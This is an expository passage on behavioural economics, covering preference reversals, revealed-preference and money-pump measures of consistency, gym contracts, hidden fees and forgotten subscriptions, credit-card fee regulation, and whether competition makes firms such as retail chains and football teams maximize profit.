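Economists had good reason to doubt these results, and two of them, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). One group of subjects received a fixed $7, and another played or sold the bets for real money. According to Braga's (2003) review of this literature in *Preference Reversal*, the fixed-payment group reversed 56% of its choices of the P bet, and the real-money group reversed 70%.

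Other sceptics raised the stakes or made them more vivid. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the amounts by 100 in play money, convertible into shares of a real prize fund. Reversals fell from 67% to 45% of P-bet choices in comparable pairs. When subjects repeated the whole experiment after playing one of their decisions for real, reversals fell only slightly, possibly by chance. Robert Reilly put each subject's starting money on the desk, which seemed to reduce reversals. Telling people the expected value of each bet also reduced them, but reversals remained common.

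Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed the existing data and found that incentives do bring choices and prices closer together. Where the incentives reward people for revealing what they really think, stable preferences plus random error fit the data as well as any model could. In that case many reversals would be slips, like most of the circles in Birnbaum's experiments. Reversals did not fade at stakes of a few dollars, but none of these studies tested what people do when they could lose a month's pay, so reversals might still fade at much higher stakes.

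Braga points out that a reversal can have several causes. The person may have intransitive preferences, or may value a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing it. The roulette-wheel procedure also reveals a person's true price only if they satisfy the independence axiom, so a reversal may occur because they violate that axiom. In each case, the person is not maximizing expected utility.

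### How much a perfect exploiter could take from a shopper

Preference reversal appears when an experimenter asks two kinds of question about the same bet, which rarely happens in ordinary shopping. To look for inconsistency in everyday spending, economists infer people's preferences from what they chose when they could have afforded other options, a method called revealed preference. They test those choices for consistency with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Andrews (2026) explains the test in *Revealed Rationality* and argues that it could also be used on AI systems.

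Here is an example with two shopping trips.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Bought | Cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £10 | £8 |
| Trip 2 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £10 | £8 |

On each of the two trips, the shopper could have bought the basket they chose on the other trip and kept £2. A shopper with stable tastes who prefers more to less would not make both choices.

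In general, let *p* stand for the prices on a trip and *x* for the basket bought, so that *p*₁·*x*₂ is what the second basket would have cost on trip 1. The shopper reveals a preference for *x*₁ over *x*₂ if

*p*₁·*x*₂ ≤ *p*₁·*x*₁,

that is, if they could have afforded *x*₂ when they bought *x*₁. The axiom requires that *x*₁ then cost at least as much as *x*₂ on trip 2. Otherwise the shopper passed over the basket they prefer when it was the cheaper one. The same must hold for longer chains, in which a shopper reveals a preference for basket 1 over basket 2, basket 2 over basket 3, and so on.

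The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some sensible utility function explains all of a shopper's purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy the axiom. If they do, no further test of the same purchases could show that the shopper is inconsistent. The shopper may still be shopping badly, since a person can consistently pursue something bad for them.

Very few real shoppers would pass such a test perfectly over hundreds of trips, so economists also measure how badly they fail. Under Afriat's cost-efficiency index, a basket counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and the index is the value of *e* below which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost £8 out of £10. If *e* is below 0.8, neither basket counts as affordable when the shopper bought the other, so the index is 0.8. Economists often take this to mean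 that the shopper wasted up to 20% of the budget, though Andrews notes that this reading is disputed.

The index can also miss a contradiction. Suppose the second basket had cost exactly £10 on trip 1. The shopper would still have broken the axiom, because on trip 2 they turned down the basket they had preferred, even though buying it would have left them £2. But if the budgets were even a penny smaller, the second basket would have been unaffordable on trip 1 and the contradiction would disappear, so the index would be a perfect 1.

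The money pump index avoids this problem by adding up what an exploiter could take. The exploiter buys the first basket at trip 2's prices for £8 and sells it to the shopper on trip 1 for £10. They also buy the second basket at trip 1's prices for £8 and sell it to the shopper on trip 2 for £10. They make £4 from the shopper's £20 of spending, so the index is 20%. In the altered example the exploiter makes only £2, and the index is 10%.

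Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum, who devised this index, applied it in 2011 to two years of supermarket records from nearly 500 households. They found many violations, but the typical one was worth only about 6% of the spending. After allowing for measurement error, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent. Even 6% overstates what a household could lose, because an exploiter would have to know what the household was going to buy, obtain the goods at another week's prices and persuade the household to trade. The figure also counts every change of taste as a mistake, so a family that bought more fruit because a child came home from university would appear exploitable.

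Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman (2014) compared people's consistency with their wealth. More than a thousand members of a Dutch household panel each divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The economists used these decisions to calculate each person's cost-efficiency index, a measure of consistency. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, and the difference persisted after they adjusted for factors such as income and education.

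This difference is much larger than the supermarket figures would suggest, but incoherence may not be what causes it. People who have more money to manage get more practice at managing it, so wealth may make people consistent. Some ability that the economists did not measure may also produce both wealth and consistency. And nobody was running a money pump on these households. Inconsistent answers in the experiment may indicate that someone makes poor financial decisions in general, without the inconsistency itself costing them money.

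### Losing money to a money pump

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) exploited subjects whose prices for bets contradicted their choices between them. They put these subjects through a cycle of trades that lost them money, then asked the same questions again. The subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. More importantly, they also avoided contradicting themselves on pairs of bets they had not seen before.

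*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes two later experiments along these lines. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical questions, where nobody could lose anything, and even to lotteries whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the $ bet, which Lichtenstein and Slovic thought they overpriced. Cherry and Shogren then taught people about money pumps using only hypothetical examples and found the same effects, so people could learn from being shown how they could lose money, without actually losing any.

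Loomes and colleagues doubt that this explains much about ordinary life. Outside a laboratory, they argue, people meet money pumps this obvious only in confidence tricks. People probably protect themselves there with a simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than with consistent preferences. Professional traders do exploit price differences, but ordinary consumers notice the results only indirectly.

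### What ordinary markets correct

Most of the evidence on ordinary trading concerns the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Loomes and colleagues report that when John List studied the effect at a sportscard market, the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. This alone does not show that trading corrects people, since those who hate parting with their cards may give up trading. But List and Millimet's *The Market*, which reports a field experiment with more than 800 subjects, also found that market experience made choices more consistent. In another of List's studies, however, professional sportscard dealers still made a mistake known as "more is less", in which people value a set of goods below a smaller set that it contains.

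Loomes and colleagues explain why a market might correct some errors and leave others alone. Suppose the highest bidder in an auction wins but pays the second-highest bid. A mug is worth £5 to you, but you mistakenly bid £8. If the next bid is £6, you pay £6 for the mug and have a reason to bid less next time. If the next bid is £4, you still get the mug for less than £5, and if someone else bids £9, you don't get it. In both of these cases you learn nothing about your mistake. People lose out only when an error leads to a bad purchase or a missed bargain, so many can go on making mistakes even after the buyers and sellers who set the price have stopped.

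Bids can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. People who are unsure what something is worth to them move towards the last price they saw, which Loomes and colleagues call shaping. They cite an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler in which groups of ten people bid repeatedly for coffee mugs. When the second-highest bid set the price, buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered theirs, so the endowment effect shrank. When the ninth-highest bid set the price, buyers lowered their bids and sellers raised theirs, so the effect grew. If repetition only revealed how much people valued the mugs, the choice of rule should not have mattered.

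Loomes and colleagues then ran repeated markets designed to control for shaping. The endowment effect faded with repetition, but preference reversal did not, even among the traders who set the price, whom the market should correct most reliably. James Cox and David Grether had earlier found that preference reversals became less frequent and less one-sided over repeated auctions, but their subjects' prices also followed the previous market price. Shaping may explain part of that improvement, because prices for the $ bet, which leaves more room for uncertainty, are easier to pull down.

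### Practice without feedback

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested how repetition affects choices when it brings no new information. They showed 308 people in laboratories in St Andrews and Bonn 15 menus of two to four lotteries, each menu five times. Nobody learned the outcome of any lottery until the end, when the experimenters played one of each person's choices for real money. People could also postpone a decision at a small expected cost.

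In the first round, 34% of participants made choices that fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries. By the fifth round, 57.5% did. The share who violated transitivity fell from 25% to 12%, and the share whose choices fitted expected utility theory rose from 24% to 40%. Violations of independence fell from 32% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some apparent inconsistency may be indifference, since someone who is indifferent between two lotteries may choose one today and the other tomorrow. When Dohmen and Gerasimou combined each person's five answers to the same menu and allowed for indifference, 26% of people fitted one stable ranking across all 75 decisions. Nobody consistently chose one lottery over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first, though these lotteries, unlike Tversky's, were not designed to produce such cycles.

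People may have become more consistent because they gradually worked out what they wanted, or because they settled on a rule and repeated it. The second explanation would fit the drop in average decision time, from 20.7 seconds in the first round to 8.1 in the last. By the strict test, more than 40% of them still contradicted themselves in the fifth round. Those who became consistent had scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who did not.

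### Why money pumps work better than practice

Having money at stake was not enough to make people consistent. Gamblers in Las Vegas were inconsistent with their own money, and so were Lichtenstein and Slovic's paid students, who had three attempts at every question. But the students were reminded only of their earlier answers to the same kind of question, so nothing drew their attention to the conflict between their choices and their prices. Chu and Chu's subjects lost money within minutes of contradicting themselves, in a way that made the contradiction obvious. Cherry and Shogren's hypothetical examples suggest that seeing the contradiction matters more than the loss, though an immediate loss helps people notice it. Repetition by itself helped more slowly and less reliably.

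Supermarket shoppers make choices repeatedly, but they cannot easily see what they lose by being inconsistent or why they lose it. Any loss is a few per cent, spread over many receipts, and no receipt lists what the same goods cost on another day. The survival of inconsistent shopping therefore fits two of the explanations, that the loss is small and that correction is weak. For preference reversal, the evidence points more clearly to weak correction. The gamblers in Las Vegas, who were not exposed to a money pump, reversed their preferences even with their own money at stake, whereas Chu and Chu's subjects quickly stopped once their reversals cost them money.

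## Gym contracts and hidden fees in competitive markets

Supermarket shoppers lose little by being inconsistent, partly because nobody is trying to profit from it. Other sellers do try, and a gym, bank or subscription service can write its contracts so that it earns most from customers who misjudge their own future behaviour. Evidence from gyms, online subscriptions and credit cards suggests that competition often doesn't stop this, even though a rival could offer the same customers a better deal.

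### Paying $17 for a $10 visit

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier, studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. Staff swiped a card at every visit, so the economists could compare what members paid with how often they came. At the two more expensive clubs, a monthly contract cost $70 to $85 a month and renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or by letter. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and ended after a year unless the member signed up again. People without a contract there could pay $12 a visit or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

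The clearest results come from 866 people who chose a monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer. In their first six months they paid about $75 a month and came 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. With the ten-visit pass they would have paid $10 a visit, and only 20% of them came often enough to pay less than that on the monthly contract. Among those who joined in the first six months of the study, the average member paid $1,423 over the whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes. For most of these members, the monthly contract was a dominated choice if they cared only about visits and money.

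Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, costing $187 in fees, and one in five waited at least four months. It can make sense for a busy person to wait a short time for a quiet day to write the cancellation letter. But a member who never intends to return loses $2.33 a day on a $70 monthly contract. If cancelling on a quiet day takes an hour that they value at $10, waiting for such a day is worth at most about four days of fees.

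Annual members had to decide after a year whether to stay. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after a year. The annual members who stayed for a second year came about six times a month, whereas all annual members had averaged 4.4 visits a month in the first year, so infrequent visitors tended to drop out when their contracts expired. Over their whole membership, annual members paid about as much as they would have with passes.

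### Overconfidence about self-control

DellaVigna and Malmendier think members expected to be more disciplined than they turned out to be. They asked 48 people at a California shopping mall how often they would visit their health club in the next month, and the average answer was 9.5 times. Someone who goes that often should buy a monthly contract. The members in New England went 4.2 times a month on average. They were not the people surveyed at the mall, but their attendance was similarly low among men and women, at nearly every age and at all three clubs.

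The model they favour assumes that anything that happens later, good or bad, counts for only a fraction β of what it would count for today. Suppose β is 0.7, and a workout takes effort worth $8 and later brings health benefits worth $10. In January, a workout in March looks worthwhile, because the effort counts for $5.60 and the benefit for $7. When March comes, the effort is immediate and counts for the full $8, while the benefit still counts for $7, so the member stays at home.

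Cancelling works the same way. If it takes $15 worth of effort and each day's delay costs $1, then cancelling tomorrow seems to cost 0.7 × $15 = $10.50 plus the lost dollar, which is less than the $15 it would cost today. The next day, waiting will look better again. People who foresee this cancel sooner. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that they would cancel within about five days on average if β were 0.8, and within 15 days even if it were 0.5. People who expect to be disciplined tomorrow keep postponing. With β at 0.7, their average delay is more than 60 days, and about a fifth of them wait longer than four months, as the gym members did.

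Only part of this is incoherence. The member chooses the wrong contract because of a false forecast, which can be consistent with their other beliefs. They are incoherent because they rank going to the gym and staying at home one way in January and the opposite way in March, when nothing has changed except that the day has arrived. A member who noticed this conflict could plan for it.

### Why an honest rival attracts nobody

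A competing gym may not profit from explaining to these people how much they were wasting, even though this would presumably win them over. Gabaix and Laibson explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), which is about extras whose prices customers overlook, such as printer ink, bank charges and hotel phone calls.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. The hotel also charges $20 for extras, such as parking and phone calls, that cost it nothing to provide. Half the guests don't think about extras when they choose a hotel, and end up buying them. The other half know about them and avoid them, for example by bringing their own phone and taking a taxi, which costs them $5 in money and trouble. The average guest spends $10 on extras, so competition between hotels pushes the price of a room down to $90. Each hotel makes $10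 on every unaware guest, loses $10 on every informed one, and breaks even overall.

Now a rival opens with rooms at $100 and free extras, and advertises the difference.

| | Room | Extras, or avoiding them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware guest, ordinary hotel | $90 | $20 | $110 |
| Informed guest, ordinary hotel | $90 | $5 | $95 |
| Any guest, honest rival | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Guests who ignore the advertisement see $90 at the ordinary hotel and $100 at the rival, so they choose the ordinary hotel. Guests who understand it learn to avoid the extras, and can then stay at the ordinary hotel for $95. The rival therefore pays for advertising that wins it no guests. The ordinary hotel has no reason to inform guests either, because informing a guest would turn its $10 profit into a $10 loss. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

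The example depends on three quantities. Let α be the share of customers who overlook the extras, *p̄* the most that a seller can charge for them, and *e* the cost of avoiding them. Under perfect competition the main product sells for α*p̄* less than it costs to supply. An informed customer receives that discount and pays *e*, so is better off with the seller who hides the price if α*p̄* is greater than *e*, that is, if

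α > *e* / *p̄*.

In the example *e*/*p̄* is 5/20, so hotels can keep hiding the price of extras as long as more than a quarter of guests overlook it. If only a fifth overlooked it, the room would cost $96, an informed guest would pay $101 in total, and the honest rival would be the better choice for that guest. The model then has an equilibrium in which hotels advertise the price of extras, charging $95 for the room and $5 for the extras, and everyone buys both. Weaker competition adds a profit margin to the room price but doesn't change the one-quarter threshold.

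Competition in this model drives hotels' profits to zero and would ruin any hotel that charged $100 while the others advertised $90. But it acts on hotels, rewarding a low advertised price. Guests who make the mistake face no competition, and the surviving hotels make money from them. Informed guests also benefit from the mistake, because they get a $100 room for $95 at the expense of guests who pay $110.

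It is harder to tell whether real markets meet the condition. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink costs about ten times as much as the printer over the printer's lifetime. In a British government survey, about half of bank customers said they did not know at all what their bank charged for common services. But people can be ignorant of a price without overlooking it. A buyer who assumes that ink will be expensive behaves like an informed guest, even without knowing the exact price.

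### Subscriptions that people forget

A hotel guest who overlooks the extras pays for them once, but someone who forgets a subscription pays every month. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to measure how many people keep paying for services they no longer want. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give the subscription service the new details. If the customer does nothing that month, the subscription ends, whereas in any other month it would continue.

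Records from a large American payment card network cover ten popular subscription services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, between 2017 and 2021. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month, but by about 8 points a month around the time a card was replaced. Spending on groceries and petrol with the same cards recovered fully afterwards, so people had not simply moved to another card.

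To estimate how much inattention adds to sellers' revenue, Einav and colleagues assumed that only some subscribers think about whether to continue in an ordinary month, but that all of them do when their card changes. The model fits the data best when subscribers to the average service have an 18% chance of reconsidering each month, which means they reconsider about once every five or six months. They then calculated how long people would subscribe if they reconsidered every month. Compared with that, inattention raised the revenue from a given group of subscribers by 87% on average. The increase was 14% for one service and 230% for another, whose subscribers stayed for 14.2 months but would have left after 3.9 if they had reconsidered every month.

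Inattention may not be the whole explanation, because people might know they no longer want the service but find it too much trouble to cancel. A second model, which assumes that everybody is attentive but that cancelling or renewing takes effort, fits nearly as well and gives an estimate of 120% for the extra revenue. In some cases it has to assume an implausibly large amount of effort, and Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause. Strulov-Shlain concludes in *Discussion*, his slides about the paper, that many subscribers, perhaps most, would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended.

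These figures are based on a fixed number of subscribers. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment in which fewer people signed up for a European newspaper when the subscription renewed automatically than when it ended by itself. So some customers foresee that they will forget to cancel, and don't sign up. A service that stopped renewing automatically would lose revenue from forgetful subscribers but gain some new ones, so its net loss would be smaller than the 87% figure suggests.

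### What happened when regulators capped the fees

Even if sellers can't afford to correct their customers' mistakes, governments may limit what the mistakes cost. In 2009 the United States passed the CARD Act, which stopped banks from charging credit card customers for going over their limit unless the customers had agreed to such charges in advance, and capped most late fees at $25.

Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the law's effect in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), using 160 million accounts at the eight largest card issuers. Before the law, fees, not counting interest, came to 7.6% of the average balance a year, and 23.3% for people with credit scores below 620. Banks lost heavily on this group's unpaid debts but still made a profit of 7.9% of balances, more than on any other group. The law did not cover small-business cards, whose fees had until then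 moved in step with those on consumer cards, so the economists used them to estimate what would have happened to consumer cards without it.

Fees fell by 1.6% of balances overall. For people with credit scores below 660, they fell by 5.3% of balances, or about $58 an account each year. Applied to all American credit card debt, the overall reduction amounts to $11.9 billion a year.

Critics had predicted that banks would raise interest rates to make up for the lost fees, as they would have in a perfectly competitive market. In the hotel example, a law that capped the price of extras at $12 would raise the price of a room from $90 to $94, and hotels would still break even. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that higher interest rates offset about 0% of the lost fees, though their data could not exclude an offset of up to 61%. They also found no drop in lending, at least in the two years for which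 they had data. Banks had apparently been keeping at least part of the fee income as profit, so competition for credit card customers had neither corrected customers' mistakes nor returned all of the money to other customers through better terms.

The same law required banks to print on each monthly statement how long it would take to clear the debt with only minimum payments, and the monthly payment that would clear it in three years. The share of accounts paying at the three-year rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest, less than 0.5% of what the limits on fees saved. Cardholders learned far less from the disclosure than Chu and Chu's laboratory subjects learned from a money pump.

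American regulators have tried to do something similar for subscriptions, with less success so far. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to apply, because the agency had omitted a required economic analysis. A 2010 law still requires online sellers to give customers a simple way to stop recurring charges. The agency sued Amazon under that law, accusing it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion.

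Einav and colleagues examined a more direct remedy, ending a subscription every six months unless the customer chooses to continue. In their models, this removes a little under half of the extra revenue. Asking customers every month would remove all of it, but would also annoy the many who want the service and are glad not to think about it.

### Convenience and commitment

Some of these customers may know that they tend to skip the gym and buy a monthly contract on purpose, so that each visit is free and they have one less excuse not to go. They would pay more per visit than the pass costs, but get the motivation they wanted. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that this could explain the high price per visit. But people who know this about themselves should also cancel within a week or two when they stop going, and shouldn't expect to go 9.5 times a month.

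Convenience also explains some of the preference for monthly contracts. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people at the mall to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, and to choose between a $70 monthly contract and $10 visits. Thirty chose to pay by the visit, but 18 preferred the monthly contract, at $14 a visit. Those 18 were paying extra for something they valued, perhaps the encouragement to go. The choices of the other 30 suggest that most people would choose differently if they forecast their visits correctly.

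Another possibility is that the staff talked people into monthly contracts or kept quiet about the passes. One group of members almost certainly knew about both options, because they had joined through a health insurer that offered them either a 20% discount on a flat-rate contract or visits at $6 each. The 1,566 of them who chose a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit on average. They can't have done so because they didn't know they could pay by the visit, though sales pressure could explain some of the overpayment.

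### Learning, reputation and the size of the loss

Gabaix and Laibson report that customers learn, paying less in bank fees the longer they have held an account. When they add learning to their model, hidden fees become much harder to sustain. Suppose a bank account brings four occasions for a $20 fee, and an informed customer can avoid each fee at a cost of $5. If unaware customers pay twice before they learn to avoid the fee, the bank can hide it only if more than half of its customers start out unaware, because α × 20 × 2 must exceed 5 × 4, where α is the share who start out unaware. If they learn after paying once, the bank can't hide the fee even if everyone starts out unaware.

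Customers have to repeat this learning for each new fee. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that a fee falls as customers get to know it, while sellers introduce new fees that nobody yet expects. New customers also arrive, and people forget. Learning is also hard when nothing prompts it. A bank fee at least appears as an unexpected charge, whereas a forgotten subscription appears as the same charge as last month.

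A reputation for fair dealing could protect customers too. Gabaix and Laibson mention Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff's suggestion that firms with expensive extras are making a mistake, and would earn more in the long run by charging little for them and becoming known for it. That may be true where extras are hard to avoid. Where they are easy to avoid, it is the informed customers who pay attention to a hotel's reputation, and they are better off in the $90 room.

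The losses are also limited. In theory, a money pump runs until its victim has nothing left, but a gym can take only its monthly fee, and only until the member notices. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the price of the extras can't rise above *p̄*, because a higher price would lead customers to complain, leave or find a last-minute way to avoid the extras, or would bring legal intervention.

Hidden fees can take little from each customer and still earn the seller a lot. The fees that the CARD Act removed averaged about $23 a year across all accounts, which gave customers little reason to study the terms of their credit cards. The head of JPMorgan Chase said the law would cost his bank up to $750 million a year.

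## Retail chains and whether firms decide more coherently than people

Gyms, hotels and banks can profit for years from mistakes that their customers keep making, but well-paid professionals also pass up gains, both in setting retail prices and in American football. These are two good tests of an argument economists have made since the 1950s, that the pressures on firms make them behave as if they were maximizing profit. Firms employ accountants and specialists, can dismiss people who decide badly, and go bankrupt if they lose money for long enough, whereas a shopper who chooses inconsistently can keep shopping.

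### Survival and the as-if argument

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that when outcomes are uncertain, the instruction to maximize profit doesn't tell a manager whether to choose a plan with a higher average profit or one with a narrower range of outcomes. He therefore looked at firms' results instead of their managers' reasoning. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking.

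Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, so will the traffic. Alchian adds that firms also copy whatever successful rivals seem to have in common, which works like heredity. Some copy badly and hit on something better, which works like mutation.

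Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953 that businesses whose behaviour did not come close to maximizing returns would be unlikely to last, because they would lose resources and need outside money to keep going. On this view, economists can assume that firms maximize profit even if no manager has ever tried to.

Alchian's earlier claim was weaker. In his account, a firm needs some profit to survive, and it can make one by doing better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform badly. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. Firms also can't be sure of finding the best policy by trial and error. Alchian compares them to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound because it would first have to go down.

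Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Once play has begun, each pair stops as soon as both players have the same number of wins. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

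### Winter's objections

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), the economist Sidney Winter asked what would have to be true for competition to select firms that maximize profit. Hodgson (1994) notes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique is less well known than Friedman's essay. Three of Winter's conditions matter here.

First, firms must have lasting routines. If a firm does well this year because of a decision it won't repeat, its growth doesn't make good decisions more common. Rivals must also be able to identify the routine, which is hard if the successful firm doesn't know why it succeeded. Second, some firm must already be using the best routine, or something close to it, because competition can only select among routines that firms have tried. Third, conditions must stay the same long enough for the better routine to win.

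A simple pricing rule shows why the third condition matters. Suppose that a 1% rise in price cuts a shop's sales by *ε*%, and call *ε* the elasticity of demand. If each item costs the shop *c*, and *ε* is constant and greater than 1, its profit is highest at the price

*p* = *c* × *ε* / (*ε* − 1).

When *ε* is 3, the best price is one and a half times the cost. A shopkeeper who adds 50% to every cost out of habit will then charge the same as a firm that calculates the best price, so competition won't favor either of them. If customers become less sensitive to price and *ε* falls to 2, the best price rises to twice the cost. The firm that calculates will raise its price, but the shopkeeper will keep adding 50%. So even a market full of firms that appear to price optimally may contain few that would respond well to new conditions.

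### One price for very different stores

A retail chain faces this problem in many places at once, because its stores serve rich and poor neighbourhoods and have different numbers of competitors nearby. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow report in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores.

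"Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains" uses records of prices and sales to estimate how sensitive customers were to price in each store, and finds large differences within the same chain. It then compares actual prices with the most profitable ones, and estimates that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year.

Suppose a chain buys a product for $1 and sells 100 a week at $1.75 in each of two stores, making $75 in each. The elasticity of demand is 2 in the first store and 3 in the second, so the best prices are $2 and $1.50. At those prices, the first store would sell about 77 a week and make $77, and the second would sell about 159 and make $79. The chain would earn about $156 a week instead of $150. Correcting a 25-cent error in each store's price adds only 4% to profit, because profit changes slowly near the best price. The chain might therefore not notice the loss from charging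 the same price in both stores.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss several explanations and emphasize two, managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. If the cause is inertia, chains are making a mistake that competition has not corrected. If it is brand image, uniform pricing may be the most profitable policy, because customers who discover that a neighbouring branch charges less may feel cheated and shop elsewhere. The estimate leaves out this cost of varying prices.

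Chains may also be unable to do better. The effect of a price change in one store is hard to separate from ordinary ups and downs in sales, and retail managers often say that marketing tailored to individual stores is hard to carry out. Uniform prices may also soften competition, because a chain that has committed to one price everywhere can't easily start a local price war.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow also find that differences in average prices between chains are broadly what profit maximization predicts, so a chain whose customers are more price-sensitive charges less overall. This is evidence against chains simply being bad at pricing. They seem to get the general level of their prices about right but fail to adjust it locally, as we would expect if head office thinks hard about one decision and avoids making thousands of smaller ones.

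### Fourth down

Brand image and softened competition are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure what a chain's best price is. Professional American football is simpler, because a team's decisions during a game affect its profits almost entirely through its chances of winning, which we can estimate. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2005) uses one recurring football decision to test whether competition leads firms to maximize profits.

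A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball lies, so most teams kick on the fourth down. They punt the ball far down the field or, if they are close enough, kick a field goal for three points. The alternative is to "go for it", using the last attempt to gain the remaining yards or score a touchdown, worth about seven points.

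Coaches had strong reasons to get this decision right. They earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than 20% of them lost or left their jobs each year. They faced the same decision every week and could see what other coaches did.

Romer gave each position on the field a value, the number of points by which a team starting there with the ball can expect to outscore an equally good opponent. That value is any points scored before the next first down or kickoff, plus the value of the new position, or minus that value if the opponent now has the ball. He estimated all the values together from 732 games between 1998 and 2000, using only the first quarters because teams adapt their play to the score later in a game. Having the ball on one's own 1-yard line was worth −1.6 points, and on one's own 15-yard line about zero.

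The clearest mistake occurs when a team is two yards from a touchdown on fourth down. After any score it must kick off to its opponent, which costs it 0.6 points, so a field goal is really worth 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4. If the team goes for it and fails, the opponent has the ball almost on its own goal line, which is worth roughly 1.5 points to the team that failed. If *p* is the chance of a touchdown, going for it is better when

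6.4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 2.4,

which means whenever *p* is above about 18%. The actual chance is about 45%. Going for it raises a team's chance of winning the game by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for a single play. Teams were in this position nine times in Romer's sample and kicked a field goal every time.

The pattern held across the whole field. Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average, but went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better.

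Coaches know things that averages leave out, such as the weather or an injury to the kicker. But if they had gone for it only when they knew their chances were unusually good, those attempts should have succeeded unusually often. Romer compared 1,338 fourth-down attempts from all parts of the game with similar third-down plays and found almost no difference. He also found no sign of lost morale after 636 very bad plays. A later reanalysis, which accounted for teams choosing when to go for it, questioned whether they punt too often. That objection applies less to the decision two yards out, because the estimated chance of success is more than twice what the team needs.

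### Why coaches kept kicking

Part of the answer is that the total loss was small. Romer estimated that better fourth-down decisions would raise a team's chance of winning a game by about 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. Over a 16-game season, luck alone gives an average team's win total a standard deviation of about two. An owner deciding whether to dismiss a coach could not notice a third of a win. And since every coach kicked too often, none fell behind the others by doing so, as with Alchian's loafing runners.

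Coaches may also have been protecting themselves. Romer mentions that if they are punished more for unusual decisions that fail than they are rewarded for those that succeed, they will all tend to do the usual thing. Alchian had noticed the same motive in business, where copying others lets a manager avoid decisions that would be "inexcusable" if they went wrong. Romer points out, though, that this only reinforces a convention and doesn't explain why the convention was cautious.

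Romer was left with two explanations for teams' caution. Fans, owners or coaches may dislike seeing the chance of winning fall during a game. To justify the punts that teams chose in some positions, they would have to mind a fall about three times as much as they enjoyed an equal rise. Or coaches may want to win but rely on intuition, which makes them too cautious. Romer proposed that time would distinguish the two, because more data and better computers would gradually correct a mistake but would not change behaviour that reflected a preference.

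For years Romer's study had no visible effect on coaches' decisions. In 2006, when an academic journal published it, the writer Michael Lewis used it on ESPN as his main example of football's resistance to new ideas. In 2013 the *New York Times* launched the 4th Down Bot, which published a recommended choice during games. *What was lost?*, a fourth-down analysis from about 2019, still reported no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions because of Romer's work. But from the late 2010s teams began to go for it much more often, and they now do so far more than when Romer collected his data.

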